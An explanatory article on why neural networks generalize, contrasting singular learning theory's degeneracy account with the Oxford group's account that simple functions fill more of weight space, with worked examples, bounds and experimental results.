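# Singularities or the volume of simple functions: two explanations of why neural networks generalize

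## The question both explanations address

In machine learning, generalization is a trained model's ability to predict well on data it was not trained on. Neural networks generalize much better than classical statistics would suggest, and researchers still do not agree on why. Two proposed explanations concern weight space, the space of all possible settings of a network's adjustable numbers. Singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, attributes good generalization to degeneracy, which means that around some of the best settings the numbers can change in certain directions with little or no effect on accuracy. The other explanation, from a group around the physicist Ard Louis at Oxford, attributes it to volume, because settings that compute simple functions fill far more of weight space than settings that compute complicated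 ones. The two ideas sound alike and share a good deal of mathematics. The dispute is over whether degeneracy explains anything about neural networks without the volume argument.

### Many ways to fit the same data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each layer multiplies its inputs by some of these weights, adds others, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training usually begins from random weights. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs match the right answers on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at each step and so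 follows a noisy path.

A network with more weights than training examples is overparameterized. Typically, an enormous number of weight settings fit the training examples perfectly. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that these settings give very different predictions on all other inputs. Because they all have the same training error, training error cannot explain why gradient descent tends to end at a setting that predicts well.

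*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) studies functions that take seven bits as input and return a single 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If a learner sees the right answer for 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) still agree with everything it has seen, one for each way of filling in the other 64 answers. A learner that picks among them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer networks, each with more than ten thousand weights, on the same 64 examples until they made no training errors. These networks did far better than chance on the unseen inputs when the target function was fairly simple, but they also did badly when it was very complex.

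That failure on complex targets is part of what needs explaining. No-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible target functions, every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs. A learner can do well only if it has an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some functions over others, and that bias happens to suit the data. An explanation of generalization has to identify the inductive bias of neural networks and its source, and give some reason why that bias suits real data.

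Large networks can express functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, even if many of their weights are redundant. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard training sets with random ones, and large networks still reached zero training error. They also proved, as Levine recounts, that a two-layer network can fit any labeling once it has two weights per training example plus one for each coordinate of the input. Training a network on correctly labeled training images together with randomly labeled test images produces a network that fits the training images perfectly and is useless on the test images. Gradient descent can therefore reach bad settings of the weights when trained on such a mixture of labels, yet it finds better settings when given only the correct training labels.

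The result challenged existing theory. A 2026 retrospective is titled *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an admitted exaggeration. Many classical guarantees depend on how many different labelings a model can fit, and they are not useful for a model that can fit every labeling. Classical Bayesian theory has a similar difficulty. Its estimate of the gap between a model's error on new data and the best achievable error grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of examples, so it predicts that a network with a billion weights will generalize poorly. In experiments, however, adding weights past a certain size often makes test error fall again, a pattern called double descent. The question also predates modern deep learning. Mingard and colleagues quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1995 listed "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the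 data?" among the field's open questions.

### Weights, functions and priors

Both explanations depend on the distinction between a neural network's weights and the function it computes. The weights are the numbers inside the network, and the function assigns an output to each input. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function, and neither does doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron while halving the weights coming out.

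Bayesian statistics describes learning as a change in probabilities. A prior is a probability distribution over the possibilities before any data arrive. For a neural network, the natural prior over weights is the distribution from which the programmer draws the random starting weights. The parameter-function map turns this into a prior over functions, in which the probability of a function is the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it. The posterior is the prior reweighted by the data, with more probability on the possibilities that made the observed data more probable and less on the rest.

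When a function must fit the training data perfectly, the reweighting sets the probability of every function that misses a training example to zero and scales up the others in proportion so that the total is again one. If two functions both fit the data, and one had a prior probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a million, the first is still a thousand times as probable afterwards. Mingard and colleagues stress that, in this case, all the variation in the posterior among functions that fit comes from the prior. SLT usually works with a graded version, in which a setting that fits slightly worse loses some probability but doesn't drop to zero.

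Kolmogorov complexity, which makes the word "simple" precise, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A function of seven binary inputs can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. A very short program can print a string of all zeros, but a string generated by 128 coin tosses most likely has no program much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, though that constant can be large compared with the complexity of a small object. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experimenters substitute a measure based on compression, and Mingard and colleagues use one from the Lempel-Ziv family. There are few short programs and very many long ones, so almost all functions are complex, and a learner with no bias towards simplicity will nearly always learn a complex one.

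### Murfet's two questions

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory (SLT), has divided the generalization puzzle into two questions. Question (i) is how an overparameterized model can generalize well at all, given classical criteria that penalize every extra parameter. Question (ii) is why neural networks in particular, out of all possible overparameterized models, generalize well on the data people give them. Answering (i) only requires showing that a huge number of parameters doesn't necessarily prevent generalization. Question (ii) is much harder because an answer has to include something specific about neural networks and something about what makes natural data natural.

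Murfet claims that SLT comes close to settling (i). The theory replaces the parameter count with a measure of degeneracy, so a huge model can have a small penalty. However, the theorems concern the limit of large data sets and may not describe data sets of realistic size. They also concern the error of Bayesian prediction, which differs from the test error of one network after one run of SGD. On (ii), Murfet grants that SLT in its present form is far from an answer, since nobody knows what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general. SLT does reduce the question of why networks predict well on natural data to the question of why they find accurate and highly degenerate solutions on that data. Murfet regards this as real progress because the link between degeneracy and prediction error is a nontrivial theorem.

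Joar Skalse, who has worked with Louis's group and is the best-known critic of SLT's claims about generalization, accepts the division. Skalse never found question (i) very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, and having "too many" parameters would not be a problem for such a reasoner. The disagreement is therefore about (ii). Skalse thinks the parameter-function map comes much closer to answering it than SLT does, and has constructed a polynomial model in which degeneracy favors the complicated functions.

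Mingard and colleagues divide the subject differently from Murfet. Their "1st-order" question is why high-capacity models such as neural networks generalize at all. Their "2nd-order" question is how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well, for instance by tuning the training procedure or changing the architecture. They set out to answer the 1st-order question. Its wording resembles Murfet's (i), but their answer is an attempt at (ii), because it relies on a bias they measured in actual networks and on the claim that real data are structured in a way that suits that bias.

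### The two explanations

Watanabe started from a gap in classical statistics, whose main theorems assume that different parameters always give different models and that any small change in the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks violate both assumptions. If a ReLU neuron never switches on, for example, the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing the network's output. A best-fitting setting of the weights is degenerate, or singular, when the loss rises unusually slowly, or not at all, as the weights move away from it in some directions. Nearly optimal settings are then unusually plentiful nearby. The learning coefficient measures how plentiful they are, with lower values for greater degeneracy. Watanabe proved that, with few examples, the Bayesian posterior can give more probability to a degenerate solution than to a slightly more accurate one, but shifts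 to more accurate solutions as data accumulate. Among equally accurate solutions, it comes to concentrate on the most degenerate. The learning coefficient also sets the rate at which the expected error of Bayesian prediction falls with more data. Neural networks were among the original motivations for this theory, which Watanabe developed with students and collaborators over about two decades. Its current advocates in deep learning include Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who apply it to AI safety.

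The Oxford account began in 2018, when Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis argued that for a wide class of input-output maps, random inputs produce simple outputs far more often than complex ones. They drew on the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, which relates the probability that a random program prints a given output to that output's Kolmogorov complexity. The same year, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied the idea to neural networks, treating the weights as the map's input and the function as its output. In a talk also titled *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Louis (2021) said that before any training, networks are exponentially biased towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues added that the strength of the bias matters, since the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity and a weak preference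 for simplicity would be outweighed by the number of complex functions. They found that the bias and this growth roughly cancel in networks that generalize well. Training data then rule out the functions that do not fit, and if the true pattern is itself fairly simple, the remaining simple functions tend to predict well. Louis and Mingard remain the account's main advocates, and the University of Oxford has promoted the 2025 paper as helping to explain why deep networks learn so effectively.

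Despite Murfet's caution about question (ii), proponents still offer degeneracy as an explanation. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) asked why a billion-parameter network does not overfit as expected and answered, "the answer from SLT is degeneracy." Hoogland put "solves" in quotation marks when saying that SLT solves the problem, and limited the claim to Bayesian learners whose test data come from the same source as their training data. But Hoogland also went further than Murfet, arguing that degeneracy reflects the algorithm a network has learned and comparing the learning coefficient to the length of a program. If this is right, low learning coefficients would go with simple algorithms, and SLT would have at least the outline of an answer to (ii). Watanabe's theorems do not establish that degeneracy reflects the learned algorithm in this way.

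Newer papers make similar claims with varying care. *Patterning* (2026) describes the learning coefficient as the quantity that determines "which algorithm the posterior favors among equal-loss alternatives". Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, summarizes the theory as the claim that "singular models generalize well" and that Bayesian inference finds the most singular one available, under assumptions that include the model being able to represent the truth exactly. But *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an April 2026 essay that is mostly favorable to theory, still calls a theory of why overparameterized networks trained with SGD generalize, and of which features they learn, "far from established".

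### Training as approximate Bayesian sampling

Both explanations treat the end point of training as roughly a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, although nobody trains a large network by computing one. Hoogland presents this as a modeling choice in which one treats SGD as an idealized Bayesian process, derives predictions, and tests them on real networks. Mingard and colleagues rely on their group's earlier experiments, in which SGD reached particular functions as often as Bayesian sampling would, to a first approximation. Given those results, Skalse, a co-author of the experiments, has declined to join critics who dismiss SLT because SGD is not Bayesian.

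The approximation has no general proof. Levine considers whether SLT's geometry predicts what gradient descent selects a central open problem. Murfet, in Filan's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, called the relation between the posterior and SGD very tricky and did not expect a solution soon. Larsson offers a possible mechanism, in which an idealized form of noisy gradient descent drifts along the set of perfect fits towards its more singular parts. However, Larsson derives only a candidate for the limiting motion and does not prove convergence. A failure of the approximation would weaken both explanations, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

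The two explanations differ over which feature of weight space determines where the posterior probability goes. Suppose two functions fit the training data equally well. In the Oxford account, the deciding feature is the total volume of weight space that computes each function, however far apart the regions are. In the SLT account, it is how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights around the best settings shrinks as the standard of accuracy rises. The two measures could rank the functions differently.

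## How much of weight space each function occupies

The volume in the Oxford account is a function's prior probability, P(f). If q(w) is the distribution of the random starting weights w, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, then

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_w = f] q(w) dw

Here f_w is the function the network computes with weights w, and the bracketed term is 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise.

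P(f) can be uneven even for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron takes one input bit x and outputs 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where w and b are drawn from independent standard Gaussians. It can compute four functions. It outputs 1 on both inputs when b and w + b are both positive. These settings form a 135-degree wedge in the plane of w and b, which holds 3/8 of the probability. The function that always outputs 0 also has probability 3/8, and the two functions that depend on the input have probability 1/8 each. A uniform prior over functions would give each of the four 1/4.

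Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for larger networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights millions of times and counting how often each function appears. This works only if the set of possible inputs is small enough for the same function to appear more than once.

### The coding-theorem bound

Levin's coding theorem provides the theoretical reason to expect a bias towards simple functions. It concerns universal computers, which can run any program. If the program is a string of random bits, each program of K bits has probability 2^(−K). An output whose shortest program has K bits therefore has at least that probability, and Levin proved that its probability is at most a constant times 2^(−K).

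A neural network is not a universal computer, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker version of the theorem for ordinary computable maps in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. For a network whose weights have finite precision, the derivation has four steps.

1. Write a program that contains the network's architecture, runs through every possible setting of the weights, and tallies how often each function appears. The result is a complete table of P(f). Running the program would take an absurdly long time, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on its length, which is short.
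2. Use the table to assign each function a binary code word, with shorter code words for more probable functions. A standard construction gives f a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) + 1 bits.
3. The program and the code word together describe f completely. The shortest description of f can't be longer than this one, so K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + C, where C covers the program and other fixed costs. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+C).
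4. Since K(f) is uncomputable, replace it with an estimate based on compression, and let two constants, a and b, absorb C and the errors of the estimate. The bound becomes P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

The first three steps are a proof, but the fourth is an assumption. Dingle and colleagues tested it on maps from several fields, including RNA folding, a model of the circadian clock and a model of financial trading, and the bound fitted well in each case. They estimated the slope a in advance by dividing the logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the largest complexity among them.

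The bound is informative only if C is small compared with K(f), so the map itself must have a short description. Dingle and colleagues built a map that violates this condition, using a 32-by-32 matrix of random plus and minus ones followed by a threshold. Some of its outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rest. Most network architectures have short descriptions, because a few lines of code specify the layers and the weights count as the map's input.

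However, the result is only an upper bound, so it implies that no complex function has high probability, but not that any simple function does. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) acknowledge in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the argument does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will follow the bound.

A model can satisfy the bound without being able to generalize. One example is a lookup table for seven-bit inputs with 128 weights, one for each possible input, where the sign of each weight is the model's answer for that input. With symmetric random weights, every one of the 2¹²⁸ functions has probability 2^(−128). This satisfies the bound, since no function of seven bits needs a description much longer than 128 bits. But the table has no bias towards simplicity, and it cannot generalize because the weights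 that fit the training examples have no influence on the other answers. Every simple map obeys the bound, so obeying it does not distinguish neural networks from models that fail to generalize.

On a universal computer, the short program for a simple output is one of the possible inputs, so the output is guaranteed its share of the probability. Simple functions have no such guarantee in a neural network. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, worked out how far below the bound a function can fall. One can specify any weight setting by naming the function it computes and giving its position in the list of all settings that compute that function. If the function is simple and the list is short, this is a short description of the weights. So if a function falls Δ bits below the bound, every weight setting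 that computes it can be compressed by about Δ bits or more, and such settings are rare. Up to a constant factor, functions at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−Δ). For Δ = 10, that is about one draw in 500.

So most random draws land near the bound, even if most functions are far below it. In RNA folding, for example, two symmetric structures had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other because the rarer one relied on isolated single bonds, which RNA seldom forms. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats having many simple but improbable outputs as typical of simplicity bias. The stronger result about random draws also holds for the lookup table, whose draws are nearly all complex functions at the bound, so whether neural networks favor simple functions has to be tested by experiment.

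### Random networks on seven-bit inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the first such experiment on a small ReLU network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output bit. They drew up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings and ranked the resulting functions by frequency. The probability of a function was close to 1/(128 ln 2 × rank), a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable constants. This formula gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws, while a uniform prior would give it about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Extrapolating the formula to all 2¹²⁸ functions gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude, of which 10¹⁰ draws can reveal only about the top ten orders. The high-probability functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

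Changing the distribution of the weights hardly altered the bias, so the experimenters could not weaken the bias to test whether generalization got worse. Mingard and colleagues describe this as the weakness of the earlier work, and they got around it by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. If we ignore the constants that neurons add, doubling every weight in a ReLU network only multiplies the output by a positive number, which leaves the classification unchanged. In a tanh network, the scale of the weights, σ_w, does affect the classification. When σ_w is large, the network is in what physicists call the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs.

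Mingard and colleagues raised σ_w from 1 to 8 in ten-layer networks with 40 neurons per layer and estimated P(f) from 10⁸ random weight settings. Simple functions were still the most probable at σ_w = 8, but the bias toward them was weaker. They then trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs, using 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more errors. They typically arrived at functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 networks typically arrived at simpler ones. The advantage of σ_w = 1 shrank as the target became more complex.

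### Why a weaker bias is not enough

The failure at σ_w = 8 occurs even though Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions there are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Complex functions are far more numerous than simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so the probability P(K) that a random network computes some function of complexity K is roughly 2^K times the probability of each such function.

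Complex functions can occupy nearly all of weight space even when each simple function occupies far more of it than each complex one. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK(f)). There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so P(K) is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α is 1, a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity. If α is 0.8, each function of complexity 20 is 2⁸⁰ times as probable as each function of complexity 120, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120. A random draw is therefore about a million times as likely to have complexity 120 as 20.

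The measured P(K) followed this pattern, nearly flat for σ_w = 1 and heavily concentrated at high complexity for σ_w = 8. The average function has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more probable, but that is still only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ each, so a hundred million draws would almost certainly miss any given one. The published paper's abstract states that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions, a somewhat stronger claim than the nearly flat curve supports.

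In another experiment, this time with 100 training examples, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a complexity limit and raised the limit step by step. When they picked uniformly among all functions that fit, the test error grew in proportion to the limit. For the σ_w = 1 network, the error barely changed once the limit was high enough to admit the target, because the network almost never produced more complex functions. In 10,000 samples for this target, the functions that fit the data all had complexity below roughly 70 for the σ_w = 1 network and above roughly 70 for the σ_w = 8 network.

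Large weights could simply have made training go wrong, which would undermine these comparisons, so Mingard and colleagues tried to predict the trained networks' behavior from the prior alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had found and multiplied the average by P(K). This predicts the complexity of the learned functions without any information about gradient descent. The predictions matched the main features of the distributions from 1,000 training runs, for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. The match is good evidence that the σ_w = 8 networks fail because of their prior, at least on seven-bit inputs.

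In the published paper, Mingard and colleagues also trained fully connected tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Test error rose as they increased σ_w or added layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. For MNIST they also drew 20,000 random ten-layer networks and found that those with σ_w = 2 computed much more complex functions than those with σ_w = 1. They measured complexity by estimating how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the gap in test error narrowed, as it had on seven-bit inputs. But the image networks were too large for them to repeat the prediction from the prior, so their argument for images relies on the resemblance to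 the seven-bit results.

The resemblance may be partly misleading, because the scale of the initial weights also affects training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied this scale in ResNets, deep image networks with shortcut connections between layers. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread in accuracy was only 4.3 points. There was no spread with a well-tuned version of SGD, which reached 94.2%.

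These ResNets also rescale the signals inside each layer, so the scale of the weights probably has little effect on which functions they compute before training. If so, large initial weights can damage generalization by slowing training, without changing the prior. Mingard and colleagues trained their image networks with SGD at the same low starting learning rate, 0.001, so slow training could explain some of the effect they found. This objection applies less to the seven-bit results, because there the prior predicted the outcome of training.

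### From volume to test error

A random weight setting that fits all n training examples should have a test error of at most roughly ln(1/p)/n, where p is the fraction of weight space, measured by the initialization distribution, that fits them all. If the examples are independent, a setting whose test error is greater than ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^n of fitting all of them, which is less than e^(−εn). Averaged over possible training sets, the bad settings that still fit therefore occupy at most e^(−εn) of weight space. They make up at most about e^(−εn)/p of all the settings that fit, and this share becomes tiny once ε is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/n.

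Valle Pérez and colleagues use a more careful version from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that bounds the error of randomized predictors:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/p) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

Here ε is the average test error over the settings that fit, and δ is the probability of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. The number of weights does not appear in the bound.

Suppose one random network in 10²⁰ fits 1,000 training examples. Then ln(1/p) is about 46, and the rough bound on the test error is 4.6%. The careful formula, with δ set at 1%, gives 5.7%. For a lookup table, the chance of matching 1,000 binary labels is 2^(−1000), so ln(1/p) is 693. The careful formula, without its small correction terms, then gives a bound of 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

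A much older argument about finite lists of hypotheses gives the same figure. Suppose we guess and check, listing random networks before seeing any data and then going through the list until one fits. We will need about 1/p networks, or 10²⁰ in this case. Classical theory shows that if a learner picks a hypothesis that fits from a list of M candidates fixed in advance, its test error is at most about ln(M)/n, and ln(10²⁰)/1000 is again 4.6%. Berchenko in 2024 and Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, both reasoned this way, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The network can express vastly more functions, but the list is finite in effect because the search stops after about 10²⁰ guesses. That is still so many that experimenters have managed to run guess and check only on very small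 training sets.

Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels. They define p* as the probability that a wide "student" network with random weights computes exactly the same function as the teacher. The teacher's function fits every training set, so the probability p that a random student fits the training set is at least p*. They prove that a random student that fits the training set has test error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of training examples n exceeds [ln(1/p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε.

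Suppose a teacher network has 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, a student has the same inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, and each parameter can take 256 values. The student has 102,001 parameters. It computes the same function as the teacher if ten of its hidden neurons have the teacher's values, which fixes 101 parameters for each, and the output neuron has the right weights on those ten, zeros on the other 990, and the right bias. This fixes 2,011 parameters in total. The other 99,990 can take any values because the zeros disconnect the surplus neurons from the output. So p* is at least 256^(−2011), and ln(1/p*) is at most about 11,150. A test error of 10% then requires about 112,000 examples, while a bound that counts all the student's parameters would require 5.7 million.

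The theorem shows how redundancy in the weights can turn a uniform distribution over weights into a very uneven prior over functions. A function that needs few of the weights leaves the rest free to vary, so it occupies more of weight space. The guarantee is loose, since 112,000 examples is a lot for a teacher with about a thousand weights, and it depends on a narrow teacher existing.

For real data, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated p with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become very wide. They reduced three image sets to two classes each and used 10,000 training images. (Fashion-MNIST consists of pictures of clothing.)

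| Network | Data | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are well above the true errors, but they put the data sets in nearly the right order, and most are better than chance. A bound of 13.4% with 10,000 examples implies a p of roughly 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is far larger than 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, the chance of getting 10,000 binary labels right by tossing coins. As Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced more of the training labels with random ones, p fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bound rose along with the true error.

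These bounds hold for any prior, so they explain generalization only where p is large enough. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. If P(f) is close to 2^(−K(f)), the assumption is that the target is simple. A target with a 100-bit description then needs about 700 examples for an error of 10%, and one with a 10,000-bit description needs about 70,000. The bounds are for a random draw from the weights that fit the data, so they apply to gradient descent only to the extent that it behaves like such a draw.

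### How architecture changes the bias

If the prior over functions explains generalization, architectures with different priors should succeed on different problems. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this on a wide range of networks in *Neural Redshift*. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a regular grid of points, and measured the resulting function's average frequency when decomposed into waves, its average order when decomposed into polynomials, and its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three measures of complexity agreed closely.

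Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight scale, consistent with the tanh results of Mingard and colleagues. Layer width had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer, removed the effect of weight scale. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity.

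Teney and colleagues also designed a network with no preference among frequencies. Its first layer is a fixed set of waves, and the weights control only their sizes and offsets. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it is useless in practice. Like the lookup table, it has a short description, so the coding-theorem bound applies to it. The bias towards simple functions therefore depends on design choices. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular partly because they produce this bias.

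A bias towards simplicity can also hurt generalization. Teney and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a task based on modular addition, which differed in how rapidly the correct answer alternates as the inputs change. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in every version but generalized only in the one with the slowest alternation. Some networks with other activations generalized in all three when the researchers multiplied the inputs to each activation by a suitable constant, and the best constant was larger for versions with faster alternation. Some activations failed at every setting, so matching a network's bias to the complexity of the target helps but is not sufficient.

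In another task, each image showed a digit next to a colored band, and either one was enough to predict the training label. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the color. The networks that read the digits best had an intermediate level of complexity before training.

Teney and colleagues tested whether complexity before training matters only because it determines where gradient descent starts. They started an architecture biased towards simplicity from weights that computed a complex function, and training did not lead to a complex solution. This supports their view that the architecture shapes both the random network and the trained one. However, a later attempt to reproduce the architectural pattern by measuring local volumes around trained networks failed.

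Most of this evidence comes from small networks, but Teney and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an early language model. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or word fragments), using new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly compressible. As in the smaller networks, replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

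*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible mechanism in transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Li and colleagues fed 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It predicted the same next token for as many as 10.2% of the sequences. The effect was much weaker in a small model based on LLaMA-2, a later design, where the top token never exceeded 0.09%. Li and colleagues traced the effect to the activation functions and the attention layers, which push the internal signals for different inputs towards a common direction. A network that gives nearly the same output for every input computes something close to a constant, the simplest kind of function. Different random weights favored different tokens, and traces of these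 initial biases survived extensive training, so Li and colleagues could use them to tell apart models that differed only in their random starting weights. But they did not measure P(f) or complexity, so it remains unclear whether the bias in transformers is strong enough to offset the 2^K growth in the number of functions.

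## The learning coefficient: how fast volume shrinks near an optimum

Singular learning theory also starts from a volume of weights, but it groups weights by how well they perform. Let L(w) be the average loss of a network with weights w over all the data it could meet, not just the training set, and let L₀ be the lowest value that any weights reach. For a tolerance ε, define

V(ε) = ∫ 1[L(w) − L₀ < ε] q(w) dw

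As before, q(w) is the distribution of the starting weights. V(ε) is the share of weight space whose loss is within ε of the best. It shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter, and Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the proof that for small ε it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the number of weights d, and the volume constant c is positive. The volume shrinks more slowly when λ is smaller. When m is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

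### Volumes for four simple losses

Suppose each weight is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the best loss is zero. If L = w², the loss is below ε when |w| < √ε, so V(ε) = √ε. If L = w⁴, the same reasoning gives V(ε) = ε^(1/4). Both losses have their only minimum at w = 0, but the second is much flatter there.

With two weights and L = w₁²w₂², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The nearly optimal settings form a thickened cross that bulges at the center, and integrating over it gives V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). As ε shrinks, the logarithmic term dominates the 1, so λ = 1/2, m = 2 and c = 1/2. The table also includes the round bowl w₁² + w₂², for which V(ε) = πε/4.

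| Loss | V(0.01) | V(10⁻⁴) | V(10⁻⁶) | λ | m | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.00100 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.0316 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.00785 | 0.0000785 | 0.000000785 | 1 | 1 | π/4 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.330 | 0.0561 | 0.00791 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |

At ε = 0.01, the cross has slightly more volume than w⁴, although its λ is twice as large. At ε = 10⁻⁶, w⁴ has four times as much volume as the cross. A smaller λ guarantees a larger volume only when ε is small enough.

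### Ordinary bowls and degenerate points

Classical statistics assumes that the loss near the optimum is a bowl, L = a₁w₁² + … + a_d w_d², with every curvature a_i positive. The settings with loss below ε fill an ellipsoid whose width in direction i is proportional to √(ε/a_i). Multiplying the d widths gives a volume proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(a₁…a_d), so λ = d/2, m = 1, and the curvatures affect only c. In one dimension, replacing w² with 100w² cuts c from 1 to 1/10 and leaves λ at 1/2.

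At a degenerate point, λ is smaller than d/2. In Filan's interview, Murfet gives the example of a model with ten weights whose loss is a sum of eight squares. Its best settings form a two-dimensional plane, and λ is 4 instead of 5. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats 2λ as the effective number of parameters. This number can be a fraction. When the loss is w⁴, for example, the single weight counts as half a parameter.

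Older measures of a minimum's flatness use curvature, usually the logarithm of the product a₁…a_d. For an ordinary bowl, c contains the same information. If any direction is completely flat, as happens in neural networks, the product is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the measure breaks down.

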